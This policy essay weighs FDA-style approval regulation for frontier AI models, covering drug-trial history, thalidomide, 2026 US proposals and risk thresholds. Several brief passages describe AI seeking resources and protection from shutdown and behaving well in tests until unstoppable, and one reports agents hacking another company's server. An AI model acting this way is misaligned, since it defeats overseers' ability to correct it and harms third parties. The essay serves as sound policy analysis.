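# Regulating AI like medicines, and where the comparison fails when the harm could be extinction

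## How medicines are approved and what approval depends on

In many countries, a company may not sell a new medicine until a government agency has examined the evidence for it and approved it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this in the United States, and dozens of national and regional regulators do it elsewhere. People who worry about artificial intelligence often cite this arrangement as a model, and several have proposed that developers should have to show that an advanced AI system is safe before releasing it. Whether that is a good idea depends heavily on why the arrangement works for drugs.

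A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), co-written by Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has long studied the FDA, describes such systems as usually costly to develop, open to misuse, and capable of disrupting whole social systems. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Writers often use the term more loosely. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), an early draft of the same argument, extends it to threats to thousands of lives or trillions of dollars. The difference matters because the survivors of a disaster that kills thousands can change the law afterwards, as Americans did in 1938 and 1962, but nobody would be left to do so after extinction.

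Some researchers think advanced AI poses a risk of human extinction. Companies are trying to build systems that match or outdo people at most intellectual work, including planning and programming. They train these systems instead of writing them line by line, and nobody has a fully dependable way to check what aims a trained system has acquired. Money, computing power and protection from shutdown would help with almost any aim, so a very capable system with the wrong aim might seek them against its developers' wishes, and might behave well in tests until it no longer had to. If such systems became capable enough, people could permanently lose the power to correct them. Some people also fear that somebody will use a model to help make a weapon, such as an engineered disease, that kills on an enormous scale. Others think all of this is too speculative to base laws on.

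### One drug, from the laboratory to the pharmacy

Before a firm tries a new compound in people, its researchers test it in the laboratory and in animals. *Pre-Clinical Research*, an older FDA handbook, describes the usual tests, which screen for genetic damage, track how the body absorbs and eliminates the compound, and check whether its breakdown products are poisonous. The FDA also regulates how laboratories do this work, including their staff, equipment and written protocols, under rules that its *Step 2* calls good laboratory practice.

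The firm then needs investigational permission, which allows it to test an unapproved product on people. This checkpoint comes years before the firm has anything to sell. The firm sends the FDA its animal data, manufacturing details, study plans and anything it already knows about the product's effects in humans. Reviewers have 30 days to assess the application. They can impose a "clinical hold", which delays or stops the study, if volunteers would face unreasonable risk, if the investigators lack qualifications or if the material for volunteers is misleading. Holds are rare. Reviewers more often send comments, and the firm keeps wide latitude in designing its trials.

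Human trials usually run in three phases before approval. The FDA's *Step 3*, part of a guide for patients, gives typical sizes and the share of drugs that go on from each phase:

| Phase | People | Usual length | What researchers want to learn | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | How the drug acts in the body, what dose people tolerate, acute side effects | About 70% |
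| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Side effects and early signs of benefit | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug helps a specific population, and its less common or slower side effects | About 25–30% |

Multiplying the shares of drugs that pass each phase shows that only six or seven of every hundred that enter Phase 1 get beyond Phase 3. Phase 2 studies are too small to establish that a drug works, and researchers use them mainly to learn more about safety and to design Phase 3 properly. Most of the safety data also come from Phase 3 because it includes most of the patients.

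For decades the FDA usually asked for two successful Phase 3 trials before approving a drug, because a single trial can succeed by luck. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) illustrate this with a pill that does nothing. One trial will favour the pill about 250 times in 10,000, while two independent trials will both favour it only about 6 times in 10,000 (0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625). Vinay Prasad, then a senior FDA official, and Martin Makary, then its commissioner, nevertheless announced in February 2026 that the default would become one sound trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as animal models or results in a related disease. They argue that drug makers now know a good deal about how a compound works before they test it, so the inert pill is the wrong thing to guard against, and that a second trial does not fix a bad design. They reserved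 the right to ask for two trials where the mechanism is unclear or the trial measures only a stand-in for health, such as a blood count.

The FDA had already been moving toward approving drugs on fewer studies. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reviewed the novel drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of supporting studies was one, a trend that Kaplan says raises concerns about the strength of the evidence. Makary left in May 2026, two weeks after Prasad, according to BioSpace's *Capricor, Replimune reviews signal FDA's return to reliability*, but the agency has continued in the same direction. In June it issued revised draft guidance on when one trial is enough, according to Mondaq's *FDA Revises Draft Guidance On Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026). Anyone who copies "the FDA standard" would therefore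 be copying one that is still changing.

After finishing its trials, the firm submits a new drug application, which must include every study and analysis, favorable or not, and the proposed label. According to the FDA's *Step 4*, the review team can refuse to accept an incomplete application; otherwise it has 6 to 10 months to decide. The medical officer and the statistician review the clinical data, a pharmacologist reviews the animal studies, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated, manipulated or withheld data. The team then makes a recommendation to a senior official, who may approve the drug, reject it or require more studies. The firm can appeal the decision.

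Even when testing is required, people can disagree about what the tests mean, and in hard cases the agency can also ask a committee of outside experts for advice. In July 2026, one of these committees voted 9 to 3 against Capricor's cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. BioSpace reported that at the meeting, the company and the agency could not agree on which statistical plan to use or even which outcome to focus on.

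After a drug is approved, the firm may have to run further trials, known as Phase 4, which typically involve several thousand patients. Firms often leave these trials unfinished. The firm must also report adverse events, and inspectors continue to visit its factories. The FDA can seek a change to the label or take the drug off the market.

### Three laws

Almost none of this existed under the first federal Food and Drugs Act, passed in 1906. *Part I*, the FDA's own account of the period, explains that the law regulated products through their labels. Officials could seize adulterated or mislabelled products and prosecute the people responsible, but manufacturers did not need permission to sell them. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the Act did not cover false claims of a cure. Congress amended it the next year to cover false claims intended to defraud, but officials found intent difficult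 to prove, according to the FDA's *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law*.

A mass poisoning in the autumn of 1937 showed the danger of selling drugs without testing them for toxicity, at a time when no law required such tests. Sulfanilamide, an effective treatment for streptococcal infections, was sold as tablets and powder, but a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the firm's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not toxicity, and the firm sent out 633 shipments. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

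The FDA put almost its entire field force of 239 inspectors and chemists to work finding the bottles. They and their helpers recovered a little over 234 of the 240 gallons. The six or so gallons that people had already drunk caused all the deaths. The legal ground for the seizures was misbranding, because "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", officials would have had no charge to bring. Ballentine points out that a few simple animal experiments would have revealed the danger.

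Congress had delayed a replacement for the 1906 Act for five years, and the deaths prompted it to pass the bill. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required manufacturers to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. But an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*.

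That deadline shaped the best-known episode in the agency's history. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a German sedative that doctors abroad also gave for morning sickness, under the name Kevadon. The file went to Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer. She thought the clinical evidence was weak, and she was suspicious of a drug that sedated people but did not put animals to sleep even in huge doses. Merrell's representatives visited and telephoned constantly. According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), she asked for more data every sixty days. By the autumn of 1961 foreign health officials had connected thalidomide with clusters of babies born with severe limb defects. Thousands of babies were eventually affected.

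Kelsey blocked the sale of Kevadon, and Americans remember this as a success, which it mostly was. But the law gave her much less control over what Merrell did with the drug while it was unapproved. Without the FDA's knowledge, the company distributed it to nearly 20,000 patients in the United States, some of them pregnant. The agency later identified 17 American cases of birth defects linked to the drug.

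The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of October 1962 addressed both problems. The FDA now had to approve each drug explicitly, nominally deciding within 180 days, so a drug was no longer approved by default when a reviewer was slow. The agency would also watch clinical trials more closely, and participants had to give informed consent, with some exceptions. The most famous change, which had little to do with thalidomide, required manufacturers to supply "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug worked, in addition to showing that it was safe. Since 1938, companies had needed to prove only safety. The law required the FDA to review the drugs it had let through in that period, and the agency eventually judged about a third of them ineffective.

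### Approval regulation

Carpenter and Ezell call the resulting system approval regulation. By their definition, a regulator requires a firm to test its product before taking some further step, such as releasing it, and uses the test data to decide whether to allow or veto that step. The 1906 Act therefore was not approval regulation, the 1938 Act was approval regulation with a veto that lapsed if unused, and the 1962 amendments supplied the full version.

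Disclosure rules, audits, inspections and conformity checks all resemble approval regulation but differ from it. A disclosure rule requires a firm to hand over information. For example, a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers of certain powerful AI models to report test results to the government, but did not require an official to approve those results before release. Audits and inspections examine a product or a factory without requiring approval for each new product. The FDA itself works this way for most food, as Carpenter notes. It inspects, but a company generally does not need its permission to sell a new food product. A conformity check is closer to approval because it happens before sale and can keep a product off the market. The European Union's AI Act requires one for high-risk uses of AI. The check determines whether the product meets a set of standards,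 whereas an approval regulator reads the experimental results and judges whether they are good enough.

Joining the two powers changes how firms behave. The regulator normally wants more evidence than the firm would collect for its own purposes, so the firm runs more trials and runs them the way the regulator prefers. The system's main costs come from those trials, much more than from the agency's decision. Firms also need to keep the agency's good opinion because they will seek approval again. A drug company earns most from its newest products, partly because patents on the old ones run out, so even a rich company depends on future approvals. A firm with one product and no plans for another would have much less reason to care what the agency thinks of it.

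### What the system relies on

Approval would mean nothing if the regulator could not tell what it was approving, who was responsible or what the tests had shown. Carpenter and Ezell set out six conditions that drug regulation more or less meets.

Approval depends on being able to identify the product. Medicine regulators oversee the molecule even more than the firm. Companies sold thalidomide under various brand names in over 40 countries, but it was the same substance everywhere, so birth defects abroad bore directly on the application Kelsey was reviewing. Researchers can also pool evidence from thousands of patients because they all took the same substance.

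Regulators must also be able to identify the firms. Thalidomide came from the German company Chemie Grünenthal, but Merrell filed the American application, so Merrell had to answer Kelsey's questions. This arrangement is normal, since the "sponsor" who prepares the file need not have discovered the drug. Development is expensive, and a company that wants a patent has to apply for it, so the agency usually knows who is making new medicines.

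Tests must be able to find and measure a drug's risks. The blood-pressure pill, like most drugs, will pass through the liver, and pharmacologists have spent decades learning how to detect liver damage, how likely it is and what it leads to. The list of things that could go wrong with a drug is endless in theory, but Carpenter and Ezell say that it is usually manageable in practice, and that harms turn up in trials often enough for ordinary statistics to work. But when Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, scientists were only beginning to understand that a drug could reach the fetus through the placenta, so a sensible list of a sedative's dangers might well have left out harm to the fetus.

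People outside the firm also have to know that a drug is being tested. Today the firm with the blood-pressure pill must register it with the FDA before a trial, and hospitals, funders and outside statisticians will know about the trial. Merrell had no such requirement with Kevadon, so it could give the drug to thousands of people without the knowledge of the official in charge of the file.

Development and sale must also be hard to hide, and much of the policing comes from outside the agency. The FDA approved the leukaemia drug imatinib in 2001. A company that tried to sell a similar drug without approval would need doctors to prescribe it and insurers to pay for it, and insurers generally cover only products on their lists. People still buy dietary supplements for their supposed health effects, and some grow their own cannabis as medicine, but it is difficult to build a large pharmaceutical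 business in secret.

The last condition is an industry and professions that make the other conditions possible. The number of drug companies is large but manageable, and far fewer work on any one disease. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation may need an industry with only a few large firms, though they admit nobody has proved it. The professions matter at least as much. In 1937 physicians in Tulsa noticed the deaths from the elixir and told the American Medical Association, whose laboratory isolated the poison and issued a public warning. The association had the first reports three days before a New York doctor alerted the FDA.

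Some of these conditions did not exist before the law. Trials are visible partly because the law makes companies register them, and the "investigational new drug" is a legal category. The industry of 1937, in which a firm could check a new mixture for taste and smell and then ship it across the country, would have met several of the conditions poorly. Carpenter and Ezell make the same point about other technologies. They argue that a missing condition does not show that approval regulation is impossible, because policy or changes in the industry may later create it.

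## Deciding whether AI models should need approval

Even if a government could create the missing conditions, it would still have to decide whether approval was worth having. The lawyer Andrew Tutt argued for approval in "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017), before most people had heard of language models. He compared complicated algorithms to drugs because outsiders cannot easily see how either works, and he expected algorithms to cause crises like the ones the FDA had faced. He wanted a federal agency that could keep the most dangerous algorithms off the market until their makers had shown them to be safe and effective.

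The idea reached Congress in May 2023, when Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, told a Senate subcommittee that models should go through an FDA-like safety review before wide release. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified at the same hearing. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a report by the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, quotes him asking for an agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. In September 2023 the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a short framework in which an independent body would license the developers of advanced general-purpose models. Congress did not enact it, and by July 2024 the AI Now Institute thought premarket enforcement of any kind was a distant prospect.

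The proposal returned unexpectedly in 2026, from the Trump administration. In April Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, previewed Mythos, a model that could quickly find and exploit decades-old flaws in widely used software. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of President Trump's National Economic Council, said the White House was considering an order to hold such models back until "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*. The White House chief of staff soon played this down. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order Trump signed in June set up a voluntary scheme and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

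Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, said on a podcast in October that a drug company has to do about a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA, and that this "seems like the very least we should have for AI" (Entrepreneur, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). He puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a few decades at 10 to 20%, which he acknowledges is a personal estimate (Financial Express, *‘Same as pharma’*). In November he went further, telling the Guardian that companies should have to give an independent authority "very good statistical evidence" that a model does more good than harm (quoted in Tom's Guide, *'We would have been better off never developing it'*).

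Two bills introduced that autumn follow the FDA's approach to different degrees. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require companies to get government authorisation to develop advanced models and approval to deploy them, and would permanently ban superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would have developers submit models to the National Security Agency (NSA) before release for a 30-day review, which the government could extend by another 30 days.

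### What approval is supposed to achieve

The AI Now Institute takes no position on whether the United States needs an AI agency. It considers separately which of the FDA's functions would be useful for regulating AI. This is a better way to judge the proposal than asking whether AI is like a drug, because a government could adopt some of the functions without the others.

The most basic function of approval is to put the burden of proof on the developer. Under most laws, the government or an injured person has to show that a product is harmful, but an approval system requires the developer to show that it is safe. The developer therefore loses when the evidence is unclear. Frances Kelsey could hold up Merrell's application for thalidomide without knowing that the drug caused birth defects, because she only had to find the company's evidence inadequate.

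Under a draft bill that Anthropic has given to members of Congress, the Department of Commerce could stop a model only by asking a federal judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The danger would have to be foreseeable, imminent and large enough to cause over $1 billion in damage or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. A government that could not tell whether a model was safe would presumably lose the case. The Gottheimer-Lawler bill falls between this approach and requiring approval. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying a model, but MeriTalk reports that it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, much as a drug application took effect by default under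 the 1938 Act.

Requiring approval also makes companies learn more about their products. A company has little reason to pay for a study that might reveal problems with its product unless it needs the study to sell the product. The AI Now Institute cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to do the research. AI companies do test their models, often by "red teaming", in which people attack a model to look for weaknesses. But the company generally chooses the methods and measures, and outsiders see little of the process. Drug companies, by contrast, have to document their reasoning for the FDA, and since 2007 the law has required them to share some of their data with the public.

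*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, estimates that 50 to 90% of spending on drug development goes on safety and quality, compared with a low single-digit percentage at AI companies. The gap is probably large, but these figures are rough. The drug figure includes spending on abandoned candidates, which account for a third of the cost in the essay's example of a $1 billion drug, and on trials that test whether the drug works. The AI figure relies on unnamed industry insiders.

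The US government already gets some of this knowledge without requiring approval. By May 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had carried out 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Federal News Network. But CAISI works under agreements with developers, and a company that expects an unwelcome result can decline to sign one. A law could require testing without giving anyone a veto, so the case for a veto depends on the other claims.

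Losing access to the market deters firms more than a fine does. The AI Now Institute argues that large technology companies treat fines as a routine expense. Suppose a company expects to earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a model before it has finished testing, and faces a one-in-four chance of a $1 billion fine. The fine costs it $250 million on average, so it does better by releasing the model. If it needs approval first, it cannot collect the $2 billion. The FDA is therefore most powerful just before a drug goes on sale, and the institute finds that the agency's power and record are much weaker afterwards. The threat of refusal works only on a company that wants to sell, and a developer that wanted a model mainly for its own research would lose much less.

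A company that will soon need another approval also has a reason to behave well. Carpenter and Ezell make this argument about drug firms, and it might apply more strongly to AI developers, who would seek approval for a new model within months. But a company that thought its next model would put it permanently ahead of its rivals might not expect to need many more approvals. The other arguments for approval also have more evidence behind them, and a pending application did not stop Merrell from handing out Kevadon without the FDA's knowledge.

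Drug companies must also show that their products work. The AI Now Institute thinks AI policy has concentrated on harm and neglected whether products work, even though judging whether a risk is worth taking requires knowing the benefits. In a drug trial, the company and the FDA agree on an "end point", a measurable outcome such as survival, or a quicker stand-in such as a smaller tumour. A regulator could choose end points for a program that reads chest X-rays, but not for a general-purpose model, because nobody knows everything people will use it for. The institute concludes that the FDA's approach suits finished applications best, and that financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, may be a better guide for the models they are built on.

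That conclusion is awkward for people who want approval because they fear extinction, since they are worried about general-purpose models. They could drop the requirement to prove effectiveness and have the regulator test only for a few catastrophic dangers. This would be closer to the 1938 Act, which required evidence only of a drug's safety, than to the 1962 amendments.

Emilia Javorsky argues in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* that before the FDA, a drug company that paid for thorough tests put itself at a disadvantage, and that a rule binding every company removed the disadvantage. Javorsky is a physician-scientist at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in frontier development. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026 and is probably the best-known opponent of approval, does not see why AI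 companies would need the government for this. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he said in September that they can slow down without Washington's permission. He is partly right, since OpenAI held back a new model that same month over safety problems, although no law required it to. But a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, and it can change its mind whenever slowing down hurts it too much.

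### What delay has cost in medicine

Requiring approval keeps out bad products, but it also keeps out or delays some good ones (false rejections) and lets some harmful ones through (false approvals). Critics of the FDA have long argued that its false rejections kill more people than its false approvals would.

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known attempt to measure the cost in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He used the pre-1962 relationship between the size of the market and the number of new drugs to predict that about 41 would have appeared each year without the 1962 amendments. The actual number was about 16. After allowing for the money patients no longer wasted on useless drugs, he estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on their spending on medicines.

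Peltzman's method counts the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time as effects of the law. Thalidomide would have made companies and doctors more cautious even if Congress had done nothing, and researchers may have been running out of easy discoveries. He also judged the value of drugs largely by how people bought them, which works only if doctors can tell which drugs are effective. The FDA later judged many older drugs ineffective, which suggests that doctors often could not tell.

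In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had a similar drug industry and lighter rules. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If Britain shows what would have happened anyway, American regulation roughly doubled the cost of finding a new drug, a somewhat smaller effect than Peltzman's comparison implies. The decline also lasted too long for one law to explain all of it. Javorsky notes that new drugs per billion dollars of research fell about eightyfold between 1950 and 2010.

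Delayed drugs are easier to see than drugs that nobody invented. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971 and found that nearly four times as many drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. People called this the "drug lag". The usual example is beta-blockers, which treat high blood pressure and other heart conditions. The FDA approved propranolol in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and took years longer to approve it for high blood pressure. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay that opposes approval for AI, says experts estimate that the beta-blocker delays caused thousands of deaths a year, but it does not name the experts or explain how they arrived at the number. Britain's faster approvals also harmed some patients. Practolol, a beta-blocker that British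 patients could get but the FDA had never approved, damaged some people's eyes and abdomens so badly that the manufacturer withdrew it from general use.

The lag has since reversed. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for its reviews. *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2012) compared regulators' decisions from 2001 to 2010 and found that the median first review took 303 days at the FDA and 366 at the European agency. Of the drugs that both approved, about 64% were approved first in the United States. The study did not time the years of trials before review, which account for most of the cost. Still, it shows that a country can make reviews much faster while keeping a demanding approval system.

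Regulators have a well-known reason to err towards delay. A drug might save 1,000 lives a year but have a one-in-twenty chance of killing 2,000 people before anyone notices the problem. Releasing it now would cause 100 deaths on average, whereas 1,000 people would die if the agency waited a year for another trial. But if the drug did kill 2,000 people, the victims could be identified, their families could sue, and a congressional committee would ask which official had approved it. If the agency waited, hardly any of the 1,000 who died would learn that a drug could have saved them. Out of Control calls these people an "invisible graveyard", and Javorsky, who favours an FDA for AI, agrees that regulators gain little from taking risks.

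This bias can weaken when the people who are waiting organise. In 1988 more than 1,000 AIDS patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand experimental treatments. The agency's decision in 2026 to accept one main trial by default is another sign that it can be pushed towards faster approval. The bias might be weaker for AI than for medicine, because a model's developers would be among the biggest losers from a delay, and they know exactly what they are losing and can afford lobbyists. An AI regulator might easily find it safer for their career to approve models too quickly.

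### Objections that are specific to AI

Sacks doubts that there is a problem large enough to justify any of this. In June 2026 he said that fears about AI are "almost like a moral panic", with "very little evidence" for an imminent catastrophe, though he was open to evidence, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. No incident that AI companies have disclosed has killed large numbers of people or done more than $1 billion in damage, as Baker Botts points out. But there is some evidence of less severe danger. In July, AI agents working on a task for OpenAI hacked into a server belonging to another company, Hugging Face, and Sacks himself described Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon". Neither fact shows that AI could cause extinction. People who take that possibility seriously think waiting for proof is reasonable only when the world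 can recover from the first failure, whereas Sacks thinks it is the normal way to make policy.

His main practical objection is that approval would be too slow. In September he told a G20 meeting that an "FDA for AI" would be a disaster, because new medicines can take years to approve while AI companies introduce new models every two months. IANS's *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20* (2026) reports that he predicted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American motor vehicle offices notorious for their queues. He would rather apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products, though he was willing to consider audits and disclosure.

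Drug approval takes years mostly because trials do. A review of an AI model can be much shorter if its tests are shorter. Whether a queue forms depends on how many reviewers the government pays for. If five developers each released a model every two months, the agency would receive 30 a year. A team that spent 30 days on each could review 12, so the agency would need three teams to keep up. Sacks has some reason to expect Congress to fund fewer. CAISI has about 30 staff, and even a think tank aligned with Trump calls it "chronically underfunded", according to Federal News Network. A more basic problem is that a 30-day review cannot find a danger that takes longer than 30 days to appear.

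Sacks also worries about China. "We're only six to nine months ahead," he said in June, "so really, every month counts." If American companies could keep working on the next model while the regulator examined the last one, a one-month review would make every release a month late, and their lead in released models would shrink by one month in total rather than by another month with each model. A review lasting six months or more could eliminate that lead.

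If AI is as useful as its makers hope, even a short delay in approving a model could mean losing large benefits. Out of Control argues that holding back a general-purpose model could do more harm than holding back a drug, because it would slow progress across the whole economy, including in medicine. This probably overstates the harm of a short review. A patient waiting for a new drug may have no treatment, but somebody waiting for a new model can keep using the old one, so a month's delay only deprives them of a month of the new model's improvements. The argument is much stronger against an agency that rejects models outright or takes years to decide.

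Many opponents also expect approval to favour large companies. Sacks told the G20 that the young founders of Google and Meta might never have found their way through a Washington bureaucracy. Javorsky describes a similar problem in drug regulation, where the cost of approval prices many small and medium-sized firms out of developing drugs, so they depend on large companies to buy or fund them. It is also reasonable to be suspicious when the head of a leading AI company asks Congress to require licences.

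The usual reply to concerns about small firms is to exempt them. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind Anthropic's draft bill would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. Such a law would not affect two students working in a garage, who could not afford to train a frontier model anyway. But an exempt company might some day build something dangerous cheaply, and no reviewer would see it.

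The argument about political misuse is harder to answer. On a podcast released on 7 November, four days after Democrats won control of Congress, Sacks predicted that they would set up a federal department to approve frontier models and that it would demand changes to the models' output. "You can't get a model released unless you address their concerns," he said, and he expected those concerns to include "disinformation and misinformation". Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports his remarks. It also reports that his own side's Commerce Department had already ordered Anthropic, on 12 June, to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everybody. The company says it received about 90 minutes' warning and no specific explanation.

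An administration can already take a model offline without an approval law. Supporters of approval can argue that a statute would be an improvement, since it could list the permitted grounds for refusal, require written reasons and let the company appeal. Before the election, senators from both parties were negotiating a bill roughly like this, which included a right to challenge decisions in federal court. But a right to sue is less useful to a company that will need the same agency's permission again in two months. The same dependence that may encourage firms to behave well would also encourage them to go along with improper demands. A law that confined reviewers to a few physical dangers, such as help with biological weapons, would make such demands easier to recognise but wouldn't rule them out.

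An approval requirement could also be challenged as a burden on speech. American courts are especially hostile to "prior restraint", in which the government blocks publication instead of punishing it afterwards. Out of Control argues that requiring approval for a tool that generates speech sounds much like this. Supporters could reply that a reviewer who tests whether a model can break into a power station is judging what the model does rather than what it says. That distinction is less clear for biological weapons, where the danger may consist of text. The AI Now Institute leaves the First Amendment question open, but suggests that a law controlling sales might be legally safer than one controlling marketing, the trigger for the FDA's drug rules.

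### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls show strong support for regulating AI, but most do not include a question about approval. In a January 2022 poll that did, 52% supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, "akin to the FDA", according to a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, quoted by the AI Now Institute. ChatGPT had not yet been released, so few respondents can have had a frontier model in mind.

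The numbers were much larger in a Quinnipiac University poll from the autumn of 2026. It found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Asked about work on powerful systems, 30% wanted to pause it until somebody could assess their safety, 47% wanted to slow it for the same reason, 14% would keep the current pace and 5% would speed up. Yet 69% also said it was important for the United States to keep competing with China. In May, Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reported that 80% of registered voters thought AI regulation should put protecting the public interest first, while 19% chose promoting innovation. The survey covered 1,002 voters and had a margin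 of error of three percentage points.

A voter who wants AI companies to meet a safety standard might not want a federal agency deciding which models people can use, since a company can meet a standard without asking anyone's permission. The question about priorities doesn't mention what people would give up for protection. Politicians can fairly read these results as permission to do something about AI, but to find out whether voters want an FDA for it, they would need to ask a more specific question that mentions the agency and the delays.

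## Setting the standard of safety when the worst outcome is extinction

A government that requires approval for AI models has to decide how safe they must be. Drug regulators approve a medicine when they expect it to do patients more good than harm, so they can approve a cancer drug with side effects they would reject in a hay fever pill. Weighing benefits against harms is a sensible place to start with AI too, though extinction changes several of the numbers in the calculation.

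### The drug regulator's sum

The FDA weighs each drug's benefits against its side effects, but it usually applies the same statistical test of whether a drug works to every disease. Trial designers normally accept a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked what that rate would be if it depended on how much harm is done by approving a useless drug and by rejecting one that works.

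An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) sets out the method. They rated the harm of each mistake on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). A false approval exposes patients to side effects without any benefit, and they used US data on injuries from medical treatment to estimate that harm at 0.07 per patient. A false rejection leaves patients with their disease, so its harm is the severity of the disease under existing treatments. They assumed an even chance that the drug works, then looked for the trial size and pass mark that would minimize total harm, including the harm of making everyone wait for the trial.

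| Disease | Severity | Best false-approval rate | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

For a trial of a given size, the method divides the harm of approving a useless drug by the harm of rejecting a working one. The regulator approves the drug if the trial result is more than that many times as likely with a working drug as with a useless one. For prostate cancer the ratio is 0.07 to 0.05, so the result must be more than about 1.4 times as likely with a working drug. For pancreatic cancer the ratio is 0.07 to 0.71, so the regulator should approve the drug even if the result is several times as likely with a useless one, because a dying patient loses little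 by trying it.

The published version gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5% for prostate cancer. These numbers probably shouldn't become policy as they stand. If a useless pancreatic cancer drug had a one-in-four chance of passing, companies would have more reason to test useless drugs, and the even odds would no longer hold. The FDA has not adopted this approach. In January 2026 it published draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence. But the first design method in the draft still ties the trial to a fixed false-approval rate, according to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026).

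The principle is still useful. The right amount of proof depends on how much harm each mistake would do, so if a false approval could kill everyone, a regulator should want a great deal of proof.

### What changes when nobody survives the mistake

A regulator who approves a harmful drug can withdraw it, and one who holds back a good drug can approve it later. If an AI model could cause extinction, only the mistake of holding back a good model can be corrected, which is the main argument for leaning towards delay. The argument is weaker because delay also does permanent harm, such as the deaths of people waiting for a treatment. Irreversibility favours waiting only if somebody will use the time to learn something or to make the model safer.

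Regulators also lose their usual way of learning, which is from past harm. Congress rewrote American drug law after two disasters, and even the figure of 0.07 in the drug analysis comes from records of patients harmed by treatment. Nobody could compile such records for extinction. Regulators might learn something about extinction risk from smaller AI accidents, but only if the causes are similar. A system that behaved well until it could no longer be stopped would produce no small accidents to learn from.

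The people at risk are different too. The case for tolerating more useless pancreatic cancer drugs depends on the same patients facing both dangers and being able to refuse the drug. Extinction would kill people who had never used a model and had no say in its release. Someone with a terminal illness could reply that they have no say in a delay either, and would happily take the risk. But they would also be risking everyone else's life, whereas a patient who takes an experimental drug risks only their own.

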